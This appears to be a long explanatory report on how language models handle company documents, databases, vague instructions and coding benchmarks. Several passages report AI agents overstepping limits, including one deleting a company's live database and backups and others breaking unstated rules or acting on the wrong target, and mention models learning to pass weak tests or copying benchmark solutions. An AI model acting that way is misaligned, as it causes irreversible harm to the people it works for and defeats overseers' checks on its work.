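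In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) used 568 invented company facts, such as a supermarket's reduction in food waste, so that models could not answer from memory. For each question, the models received one correct document along with others that were outdated, false or irrelevant. Three small models answered no questions correctly without documents. They got 11–18% right when given five documents in the ordinary way, and 7–11% with ten documents, which included more wrong and irrelevant ones.

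The researchers withheld the documents' recorded dates, although some dates appeared in the texts. Even a careful human reader would have struggled with some of these questions. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what a large current model can do with dated documents, but they illustrate the risk of discarding dates during indexing.

Dates settle only some conflicts. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, argue that the right response depends on why the sources differ. They sorted the web results for 458 queries into five categories, each with its own appropriate response:

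- If there is no conflict, the model should answer plainly.
- If the sources complement each other, it should combine them. The shop's consumer and trade limits are an example.
- If opinions or research findings differ, it should describe the disagreement. Rival rules from sales and finance call for similar treatment.
- If one source is outdated, it should use the newer one.
- If one source is false, it should disregard it.

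When given only the search results, the models responded appropriately to 59–68% of the queries. Their main problem was how they presented what they found. On questions with a single correct answer, they included it 87–92% of the time, but they sometimes presented an outdated figure as a rival view or gave only one side of a dispute. Telling the models which category applied raised appropriate responses by an average of 24 points, but they identified the category correctly on their own in only 53–65% of cases. The tests used web queries and older models, but companies face a worse version of the same problem because the fact that explains a conflict, such as which customers have trade accounts, may be something that staff know but nobody has written down.

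Instructions also seem to matter. In the test by Miao and colleagues, all 13 models recognised conflicts more often when the prompt included explicit rules for handling gaps or conflicts in the sources. The researchers did not assign the rules at random, so those prompts may have differed in other ways. Models that reason at length before answering also tended to do better. DeepSeek-R1 recognised 44.3% of the conflicts, against 29.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1, its counterpart without extended reasoning. A company can also look for conflicts before anyone asks a question. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes software that compares each new passage with similar existing ones and has a user resolve any contradiction.

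### Questions that the documents do not answer

When no document contains the answer, the model should say so. GPT-5.4 did this on all 20 such questions in EnterpriseRAG-Bench, whichever search method it used. Earlier models were much less reliable. Choubey and colleagues simulated a software company in which agents correctly identified between 6% and 64% of 699 unanswerable questions, depending on the model. Miao and colleagues tested 13 models, and the best declined to answer in 42.7% of the cases where it should have, while the worst did so in 6.6%.

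Newer models may be better at this, but the tests also used different questions and systems, so the improvement is hard to measure. Twenty questions are too few to show that the problem is gone.

A missing exception is harder to handle because the documents seem to answer the question, as they did before the shop's manager wrote down the rule about late parcels. Even a model that has learned to admit when it lacks an answer gets little indication that anything is missing. The same thing happens when the exception is written down but the search misses it, because the model receives the same passages in both cases.

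### Questions to databases

Companies keep many of their facts in databases. To reach them, a model translates the question into SQL, the standard database query language, and the database runs the query and returns a figure or a list. The relevant documentation explains what each column in the tables contains, what the codes mean and how the firm calculates its figures.

Suppose the shop's manager asks what share of May's orders ended in a refund. The orders table has 4,000 rows for May, and 190 of those orders led to refunds. Another 200 have the status code 9. The staff know that code 9 means the customer cancelled before dispatch and that the shop leaves such orders out of its statistics, but nobody has written this down. A model that counts every row will report 4.75%, when the shop's own figure is 5% (190 of 3,800). Both queries run without an error and give reasonable-looking results.

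Blank fields can cause similar mistakes. Suppose 90 of 100 parcels took an average of 3 days to arrive, while the other 10 took 15 days but have no recorded delivery date. SQL's average function skips blanks, so it returns 3 days instead of 4.2. To check this average, the manager would have to read the query and know about the missing dates, whereas a person who doubts an answer about refunds can open the page it came from.

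For years, researchers tested models on databases much simpler than a company's. The best-known test, Spider, has 10,181 questions about 200 databases. Its successor, Spider 2.0, has 632 problems based on real company workflows. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) notes that Spider 2.0's databases often have more than a thousand columns and that some problems require several dialects of SQL. *Agentic Jackal* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from over 90% on Spider to roughly 21% on Spider 2.0.

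Scores have since risen. Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite* leaderboard, which covers a version of the test limited to writing queries, lists 52.9% for Interfaze's own model, 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 26.7% for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 21%, because the Lite version differs from the full test and Interfaze sells the model it ranks first. The leading models on this list still get nearly half of the queries wrong.

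Missing documentation cannot explain all of these errors. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) describes a 547-problem version of the test in which the model receives supporting documentation and the database structure. Large databases and long queries are difficult even with documentation. The test's maintainers also found that many problems have several valid queries with different correct results, and they have kept revising the answer key. Some apparent errors were therefore caused by flaws in the question or the marking.

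*BEAVER* (2024) is closer to the shop's problem. Its questions are about real, private data warehouses, the large databases that organisations build for internal reporting. A model cannot have learned their codes and conventions from public text. *GROUND* (2026) summarises the finding that models which excel on public tests perform poorly on BEAVER. *GROUND* also mentions a newer test, EntSQL, that adds internal metrics, reporting conventions and organisational rules.

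Records of past database queries by staff may contain some of this knowledge. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 BEAVER questions, giving it past queries, reference cards summarising those queries, or both. The combination scored highest, but with only 300 questions, the differences were too small to show which was best.

Models also make mistakes when a request is worded differently from the system it refers to. *Agentic Jackal* tested requests for Jira, a program companies use to track tasks and support tickets. Models correctly translated over 90% of requests that closely followed the terms of Jira's query language, but fewer than 30% of those that said the same thing in other words. For the reworded requests, the models had to work out which field and value a phrase referred to, much as a document search has to connect "send this back" with "refund".

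### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows what can happen when a customer receives one of two contradictory answers.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. On the same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot's reply, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page headed "Bereavement travel", and the policy on that page did not apply to requests made after the journey.

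Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund within the 90 days. Air Canada refused. An employee pointed to the linked page but admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The company noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers rejected both arguments, finding that the chatbot was part of the company's website and that the company was responsible for everything on it. He also found that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust the page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and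 fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The decision does not explain why the chatbot was wrong, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The cause could have been an outdated script, a bad document or an invented answer, so the case is not evidence of how often retrieval fails. It does show that publishing the correct rule was not enough to protect the company, even though the chatbot's reply linked to that rule.

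## What happens when the task is specified vaguely

Even when the documents are correct and the search finds the right ones, the refund assistant can still misinterpret its manager's instruction to "clear the refund queue". Several research teams have measured how language models respond to vague instructions like this.

### Six kinds of vague instruction

The goal, the inputs and the limits on what the agent may do can each be *ambiguous* or *missing*, which gives six kinds of underspecification.

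Suppose the manager's full instruction would be, "Decide every open refund request under the current policy page, pay the ones that qualify, and ask me before paying more than $200." Each row of the table changes only one part of that instruction.

| Part affected | What the manager writes instead | What the assistant cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | "Clear the open refund requests" | Whether to pay them, decide them or just close them |
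| Goal, missing | "Here are the open refund requests and the current policy page" | What to do with them |
| Inputs, ambiguous | "Decide the requests under our refund policy" | Which of two conflicting pages is the policy |
| Inputs, missing | "Decide the requests" | Which rules apply and where to find them |
| Limits, ambiguous | "Ask me before paying a large refund" | Whether $250 is large |
| Limits, missing | Nothing about approval | That some payments need approval |

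A missing goal is easier for an assistant to notice than a missing limit. Without a goal, it has no obvious next step, so it has a reason to stop. But if it hasn't been told about the $200 limit, it can pay a $900 refund without noticing that anything is missing.

### Vague, hard and undecided tasks

A clear task can still be too hard. "List every dishonest claim among last year's 10,000 refunds, with the evidence for each" leaves little doubt about what the manager wants, but the assistant may be unable to do it. One way to tell a vague task from a hard one is to see whether the manager could fix the problem by answering a question. A manager who told the assistant to "clear" the refund claims could explain that this means deciding each claim, but a manager who asked for the list of dishonest claims may have nothing useful to add.

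Sometimes the manager cannot answer because the shop has not decided, for example, whether loyal customers should get extra time. Asking can prompt a decision, but a model cannot infer one that nobody has made. People also change their minds once they see a draft. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) simulated users who revised details or switched to a different request during a conversation. In most cases the models did worse than when they received the problem in one message, and their accuracy fell by up to about 30% in relative terms.

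In most experiments on underspecification, researchers start with a complete instruction that has a known right result, remove part of the instruction, and measure how much worse the model does. These experiments leave out tasks where nobody has decided what the right result is.

### Why instructions stay incomplete

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A contract is *incomplete* if it does not specify what each party must do in every situation that could arise, and nearly all contracts are incomplete. Covering every situation would cost too much, even if somebody could foresee them all. If refund requests can differ in ten yes-or-no ways, such as whether the parcel was late or the customer has a trade account, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a small shop may never see most of them. Some terms would also be hard to enforce, because a court has more trouble establishing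 whether an employee used good judgement than whether they came to work.

Firms manage with incomplete contracts because people can fill the gaps later. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1937 that an employment contract mostly sets the limits within which an employer can give orders, and leaves the orders themselves for later. The economist Oliver Hart studied who should have the right to decide in situations the contract does not cover.

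*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies this theory to AI by comparing the objective a designer gives an AI system to a contract that is bound to leave things out. In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase without being told, because people understand that the job includes not breaking things. The robot's reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot has no incentive to avoid it.

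People can therefore cope with a vague instruction by relying on norms they share with the person who gave it and by taking corrections as they work. Experiments test how far language models can do the same.

### AM-Bench: seven versions of each task

AM-Bench is the most systematic of these experiments. Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks from two earlier tests of agents. About half are office work, such as filtering bank transactions, reviewing expenses or finding a meeting time, and most of the others are technical, such as repairing a software installation. Each task has one complete version and six underspecified ones, which GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and the researchers reviewed.

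The researchers paired each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each of four harnesses. Every pairing attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs, or 2,880 for each type of instruction. Software checked whether the agent had finished the intended task and kept to the limits in the full instruction, including any it had not been told about. A run succeeded only if it passed both checks.

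The table gives percentages of runs. The last column is the researchers' estimate of the success rate if somebody had answered the agents' questions.

| Instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Succeeded | Asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
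| Inputs ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Inputs missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Limits missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Agents failed 23.5% of runs with complete instructions, so those failures come from the difficulty of the tasks, the five-minute time limit or weaknesses in the agents. The additional failures when instructions were underspecified come from the changes to the instructions. Each type of underspecification lowered the success rate on at least 45 of the 48 tasks.

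When the goal was missing, 80% of runs broke no rules but did not complete the task. When the inputs were ambiguous, agents used an average of 181,100 tokens, compared with 106,900 for the complete instruction, perhaps because they searched for and compared possible sources.

Results also became less predictable. With complete instructions, 67% of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded in all three attempts. With an ambiguous goal, 39.7% succeeded at least once, but only 10.8% succeeded in all three. A manager who gets one good result from a vague instruction therefore has little assurance that the next attempt will succeed.

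### Why missing limits did not stop the work

When the limits were missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with the full instruction, but they broke the intended limits in every task they finished. An agent needs a goal and inputs to do the work, whereas a limit only rules out some ways of doing it. The refund assistant can pay a $900 refund whether or not it knows about the approval rule.

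However, the 0% success rate overstates the effect of simply leaving out a limit. In one task, the agent has to find meeting times and draft an invitation. The full instruction forbids it to open protected profiles and "validation packets". The version with missing limits removes this rule and also tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The descriptions of the restricted tools no longer warn that the material is private, so an agent following its instructions would open it, as would many employees.

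The version with ambiguous limits is a somewhat better test, though it also presents the restricted tools as relevant to the task. In the scheduling example, it still bans clearly secret material but lets the agent decide whether it needs the profile. Agents kept to the limits in 46.6% of these runs, compared with more than 90% of runs where the goal or inputs were unclear but the limits were still stated. Companies have good reason to state limits, since agents usually obeyed the stated ones.

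### What the AM-Bench scores measure

AM-Bench scores each run against an intention that the researchers deliberately withheld from the agent, so an agent can do sensible work and still fail. This makes the score a poor measure of the agent's skill, but it does reflect whether a manager would get what they wanted. A manager who wanted decisions gains little from neatly closed tickets, even if closing them was a sensible reading of "clear".

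Agents' questions are a more serious problem for the scoring. No one replied to the agents, so a run in which an agent stopped to ask what to do usually counted as a failure, even though asking was often the right response. To correct for this, whenever a run contained a question, the researchers replaced its score with that agent's average score on the complete version of the task.

This correction assumes that the answer would have supplied all the missing information and that the agent would then have worked as well as it did with full instructions. It also ignores any limits the agent broke before it asked. The estimates therefore favor the agents that asked, yet the success rate stays below 37% for all six types of vague instruction.

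When limits were missing, agents asked a question in only 4.9% of runs. The estimated success rate in those runs was 64.8%, so their questions would have been useful. But because agents asked so rarely, the questions addressed only 4.2% of the failures that full information could have prevented.

### Giving the agent somebody to ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two pieces of information from existing tasks to create 285 underspecified versions. They tested agents on these versions and gave some of them a tool for questioning a simulated user, a language model that knew the full instruction but would answer only questions about the missing information.

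The tasks came from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates work such as finance and human resources at a software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real code. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that the models solved at least once in three attempts.

| Source of tasks | Full instruction | Information removed | Information removed, user available |
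|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96 | 44 | 73 |
| TheAgentCompany | 66 | 30 | 37 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91 | 73 | 79 |

Asking questions helped, but it rarely restored the original performance. On the simulated office work, it recovered only 7 of the 36 points lost. One likely reason is that agents asked poor questions. A model that reviewed the runs found frequent problems with the questions, most often that several were combined into one. It also found that asking too little was more common in failed runs.

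The size of these drops depends partly on how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They first ran agents on each underspecified version. They called the missing information "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed and "benign" if the agents reliably worked it out. They then selected a mixture in which half of the MCP-Atlas versions were outcome-critical, but only 31% of the SWE-Bench Pro versions were. Because agents were bound to do badly on outcome-critical versions, the smaller drop on SWE-Bench Pro does not show that vague instructions do less harm in programming.

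The pool they chose from gives a better idea of how often gaps matter. Among 233 versions of the simulated office tasks, agents always failed on 146, had mixed results on 54 and coped reliably with 15. The remaining 18 had turned into different tasks that the agents could complete as written. But this pool is also skewed towards damaging gaps, because the researchers used a model to find information that seemed important and hard to guess.

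The experiment also suggests that vague wording can do more harm than missing information. A small model solved 29.6% of the office tasks when the researchers deleted information from them, and 19.2% when they replaced that information with words such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase encourages the model to guess confidently, while a deletion can make the gap easier to see.

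AM-Bench found the opposite, that missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. The two findings are compatible because the ambiguous versions in AM-Bench often keep useful clues, such as a list of possible sources, whereas a phrase like "the file" may contain almost no information.

Another test, OpenAI's GDPval (2025), has models produce work such as reports and spreadsheets from 44 occupations. In a side experiment, GPT-5's work got worse when the task descriptions were shorter and gave less background. This supports the same conclusion for professional work, but the shortened descriptions left out several kinds of information at once, so the experiment does not show which kind mattered most.

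### Acting on the wrong thing

A wrong guess matters more when the agent can delete or change something. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a test environment. Its instruction didn't confine it there, and it deleted the company's live database and backups, disrupting car-rental businesses that used the system.

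UnderSpecBench tests agents on 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting an old copy of some code or silencing an alert. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each job, 2,208 in total. They varied how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one, but kept the surroundings and the correct action the same. Agents worked in isolated copies of these systems, without a person approving each step.

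Agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of runs, depending on the combination of model and harness, by acting on the wrong object or doing more than the job required. In many of the other runs, the agent took no action. Among only the runs in which it acted, the rate was 55.8% to 67.8%.

An unclear target reduced accuracy the most. When the instruction named the exact object, 67.9% of the runs with an action were fully correct, compared with 8.6% when it used a phrase such as "the old one", which could fit several objects. An unclear action had a smaller effect, reducing the share of correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%. If only one object fits the description, an agent can often work out what to do with it.

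The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to shared systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Most careful employees would probably check before making an irreversible change that affects other people, even if their instructions didn't tell them to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's vase example involves the same type of unwritten norm.

These rates show what vague wording can do to an unsupervised agent, but they do not predict how often such accidents happen in companies. Most of the models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were small, and Ji and colleagues turned off the confirmations that many companies would keep. Real staff would also know things about the systems that could identify the right target.

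### When models ask for clarification

Whether an agent asks the user a question depends on the model, but also heavily on its harness. In AM-Bench, agents in the NullClaw harness asked a question in 26.6% of the underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs with NullClaw and in 3.0% with OpenClaw. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from a dedicated tool for asking the user.

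A model that has a tool for asking questions may not use it. Every agent in LHAW's interactive runs had such a tool. On the code repairs, GPT-5.2 used it in 81% of attempts and gained 22 points from its questions, while Gemini 3 Flash never used it and lost one point.

How often agents ask for clarification also depends on what information is missing. In UnderSpecBench, agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but the danger of the action made little difference. Ji and colleagues explain that when an agent can see three old files, the obvious question is which one the user means. A dangerous action does not point to any particular missing fact. This would also explain why the agents in AM-Bench asked most often when the goal was missing and least often when the limits were missing.

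Each question an agent asks interrupts somebody, so asking more is not always better. Pu and colleagues told one group of agents that the user was waiting to answer questions and another that the user was a busy executive who should be disturbed only when necessary. Over 300 runs each, the first group asked 266 questions and the second asked 124. The first group's average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points and the second's by 16.7, so the second group got about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions.

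### When the information arrives later

Managers often explain a task bit by bit, which works with colleagues because they can adjust as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do the same. They split complete instructions for six types of task, including database queries, calculations and summaries, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message.

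In one example, a user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the message about melting will calculate three hours. The right answer is five hours, because 8 snowballs melt each hour, so he gains only 12 an hour.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Different wording was not the main cause, because models given the same pieces in a single message kept 95.1% of their original score.

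The models could still do the tasks. Their best attempts scored only 16% lower, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. They tended to offer a full answer too early, filling in details the user had not given, and then to build on that answer even after new information contradicted it. Repeating all the information at the end helped only partly, raising GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 for the full instruction. In a later version of the paper, Laban and colleagues (2026) report that warning the models to expect an incomplete instruction raised their scores by only about 1%.

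Newer models have improved somewhat. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the same team tested models from GPT-5 onward and found that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The biggest improvement was in programming, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) also found losses in all five models it tested. The losses were relatively large for database queries and requests to operate software, and smallest for summaries.

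The problem also affects document search. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) gave models questions that required several pieces of evidence. Retrieval improved their answers, but they still did worse when the question arrived in parts. Splitting the question changes what the search finds, so a customer who mentions the late parcel only in a third message may get different policy passages from one who mentions it at the start.

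These experiments compare models with themselves, so they do not show how well people would do in the same conversations. Laban and colleagues think real conversations are probably harder, because real users misunderstand things, give up or never supply the missing detail. But a manager who sees a wrong answer can point out the mistake, which may help the model more than the next piece of information would.

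### How much capable models can infer

One reply to the incomplete-contract argument is that language models have already learned many of the norms that people rely on. The robot in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example is guided only by its reward, but a language model has learned from its training text that employers dislike broken vases. The shop's manager does not have to tell a capable assistant to be polite or keep customers' addresses private. If models keep getting better at applying unstated norms, vague instructions should matter less.

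LHAW offers some support for this view. When Pu and colleagues removed background knowledge from MCP-Atlas tasks, such as the meaning of a technical term or a common convention, the models still solved 75% to 92% of them. When part of the goal, the limits or the inputs was missing, they solved 31% to 49%. The first result seems to rest on only about a dozen tasks, but the difference is large. It also makes sense, because training data includes general conventions but usually not the name of a particular company's file.

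General ability has not been enough for models to handle underspecified instructions well. In AM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the five models on complete instructions, at about 84%, but only 17% on underspecified ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded on about 82% of tasks with complete instructions and did best of the five on underspecified ones, at 25%. It also stayed ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in the estimates that gave credit for asking questions. Huang and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, and stronger models like it may do better.

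A model that has only the instruction cannot know some requirements. The shop could have set its approval limit at $100 or $500 as easily as $200, and general knowledge would not reveal which. A capable assistant could still infer that a shop probably has some limit on what an assistant may pay, and ask about it before sending $900. This is much easier than guessing the number, but the agents in AM-Bench asked least often in this situation.

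## Why source code is a more favourable domain

AM-Bench showed that vague instructions also cause failures in technical work. So if language models are more useful to programmers than to other office staff, clear instructions cannot be the only reason.

### Four advantages of software

Programmers keep a project's code in a *repository*, a shared store that also records past changes. An *issue* is a report of a bug or a request for a feature. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the main version. This way of working contributes to four advantages that people often treat as one.

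One advantage is the huge public stock of code. Many projects publish the request behind a change, the discussion about it and the finished result. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) attributes the early use of language models in programming to this large supply of training data and to the structured nature of code. A model learns from this public code during training, so every company that uses the model benefits.

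Software also has verifiers. A *compiler*, which translates code into instructions for a computer, rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. An automated test runs the program on a chosen case and compares the result with the expected one. If the shop in the refund example uses software to calculate deadlines, a test can enter a parcel that arrived on day 14 and check that the program accepts a refund request on day 35. An agent can run these tests as it works and correct its mistakes before anyone sees them.

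A repository also holds most of the context an agent needs, and it is more reliable than a collection of office documents. A refund page only describes what staff are supposed to do, whereas code shows what the program does because the computer runs it, even if the comments are out of date.

Finally, programmers can undo most mistakes easily. They save their work in *commits*, recorded sets of changes that they can reverse, and they can work on a separate copy until a colleague approves the result. This protection ends when a program acts on the outside world. Restoring old code would not have brought back the customer database that an agent deleted at PocketOS, and would not recover a $900 refund.

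Some work has only some of these advantages. A company's private software may have good tests and a tidy repository, but it was probably not in a model's training data. Matching payments to invoices is easy to check because the totals must agree, but few firms publish accounts in that much detail for a model to learn from. Such office work may still suit a model better than designing a program for a client who cannot say what it should do.

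### From a past change to a training task

SWE-bench, a test of coding agents from 2023, shows how a finished piece of programming can become a task with its own verifier. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Find an issue that programmers have already resolved in a public project, and the pull request that resolved it.
2. Restore the project's files to their state before the change.
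3. Use the text of the issue as the task specification.
4. Run the project's tests on the old code and the new code. Tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code can show whether a solution fixes the problem. Tests that pass on both can show whether it breaks something else.
5. Give an agent the issue and the old files, but hide the tests. When it has finished, run both sets of tests. The agent succeeds only if its solution passes all of them.

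SWE-bench is used to test models, but a developer can apply the same steps to other past changes to make training material. A model can learn from this material by imitating the programmers' solutions, much as it learns from other text. It can also learn by trial and error through *reinforcement learning*, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a reward.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, and two pass all the tests. Each pass gets a reward of 1 and each failure gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25. In one common version of the method, the training software subtracts the average from each reward, which gives +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed attempts less likely.

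If all eight attempts at a task fail, or all eight pass, every adjusted reward is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Developers therefore need many tasks of suitable difficulty, and the history of public code can supply them. Computers can run the tests continuously without a person reading the answers.

Because the reward depends only on the tests, a model can find a solution that no programmer considered, but it can also learn to pass a weak test without solving the problem.

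### The same steps for a refund and a sales strategy

The procedure works less well for the shop's other decisions.

| Step | Fixing a bug | Deciding a refund exception | Choosing a sales strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a finished case | Public projects have many | The shop has old tickets | The shop chooses a strategy about once a year |
| Restore the earlier situation | The repository has the old files | The policy page has changed, and the manager approved some cases by phone | Nobody can bring back last year's customers and competitors |
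| Reuse the request | The issue describes the problem | The customer's message describes the claim | The owner asked for "more sales" |
| Check a new answer | A computer runs the tests | Someone compares it with the manager's decision, which may have been wrong | The shop waits months for sales figures |
| Try again | A computer restores the files | A model can decide the same ticket again | The shop needs another year |

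For refunds, the main difficulties are reconstructing the original situation and checking the answer. If a ticket lacks the delivery date that justified an exception, a model still earns a reward of 1 for approving the request. Training on such tickets could teach it to approve late requests in general. If the manager once refused a valid claim by mistake, training would also penalise the right answer.

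The shop could fix much of this by recording delivery dates and the reasons for its decisions. Once the manager states the exception for late parcels, a program can check the deadline with simple arithmetic. So the shop lacks a verifier partly because it lacks documentation. A written rule would help less with dishonest claims, because the shop may never find out which customers lied.

A sales strategy is much harder to check. Suppose one strategy would give a shop yearly sales 3% higher than another, but sales also vary by about 10% from year to year for unrelated reasons. The shop would have to use each strategy for about 90 years before the expected difference was twice its standard error, a common threshold for distinguishing an effect from chance. Large firms can check smaller decisions faster, for example by showing two versions of an advertisement to thousands of randomly chosen customers,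 but this doesn't test the strategy behind the advertisement.

### Vague requests in public code

Programmers, like office workers, can receive unclear requests. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, most of which were originally written for other people working on the same project. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution.

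These rates are probably overestimates. Three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI used the most severe of their ratings. The reviewers were also not necessarily experts in the projects, so requests that were clear to the original programmers may have puzzled them. A model without the project's shared knowledge is in a similar position.

One issue came from scikit-learn, a collection of machine-learning tools. A user reported that a function ignored an option called "copy" and asked whether they had missed something. The user did not say what the function should do instead. To pass the hidden test, an agent had to make the program display a warning in the exact words the programmers chose in a later discussion, which the agent could not see.

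OpenAI removed the flagged tasks and selected 500 of the rest for a new test, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on the new one. The new test contained a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the flawed tasks had evidently caused the original test to underestimate the model's ability.

The new test still had flaws. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the full set. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated a lower share of flawed tasks, at 5–10%.

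The audit also found that every leading model OpenAI examined had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them involved Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests for that task required an option named "edit_only", which the task description did not mention, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this option around version 4.1.

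A model's memory of public code makes tests unreliable, but it also helps in ordinary work. The model can fill a gap in a request with facts it has learned about a well-known project, but it cannot do this for a company's private software.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some task descriptions omit requirements that the tests enforce, and some tests are so weak that incomplete solutions pass. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% passed at least a third of the broken ones.

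Weak tests may account for some of those passes, and copied solutions for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

These audits weaken the premise that code suffers less from vague instructions. They do not show whether office requests are vaguer, because the reviewers looked only at code. However, a vague request may cause fewer problems in a repository. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, it gave its reviewing agents access to each project's files so that they could distinguish missing requirements from ambiguities that the nearby code resolved. An assistant with an ambiguous refund request can also search the shop's documents, but those documents are less likely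 to contain the answer.

### Unwritten rules and the limits of tests

Experienced programmers also rely on knowledge they have not written down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large public projects, where they had worked for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task.

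The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. Several complained that the tools lacked undocumented knowledge about the project. One said that AI "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits". Another described a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual case involving older versions, and said this was hard to explain to the model.

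Becker and colleagues list this missing knowledge among five likely causes of the slowdown. The others are the developers' expertise, the size of the projects, unreliable AI output, and excessive optimism about the tools. The evidence on missing knowledge comes mainly from the developers' comments, so the trial does not show how much of the slowdown the missing knowledge caused.

The slowdown result is now dated, because the tools were from February to June 2025. A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new participants took an estimated 4% less. The margins of error for both groups include zero.

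The follow-up probably underestimates the benefit. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR therefore thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

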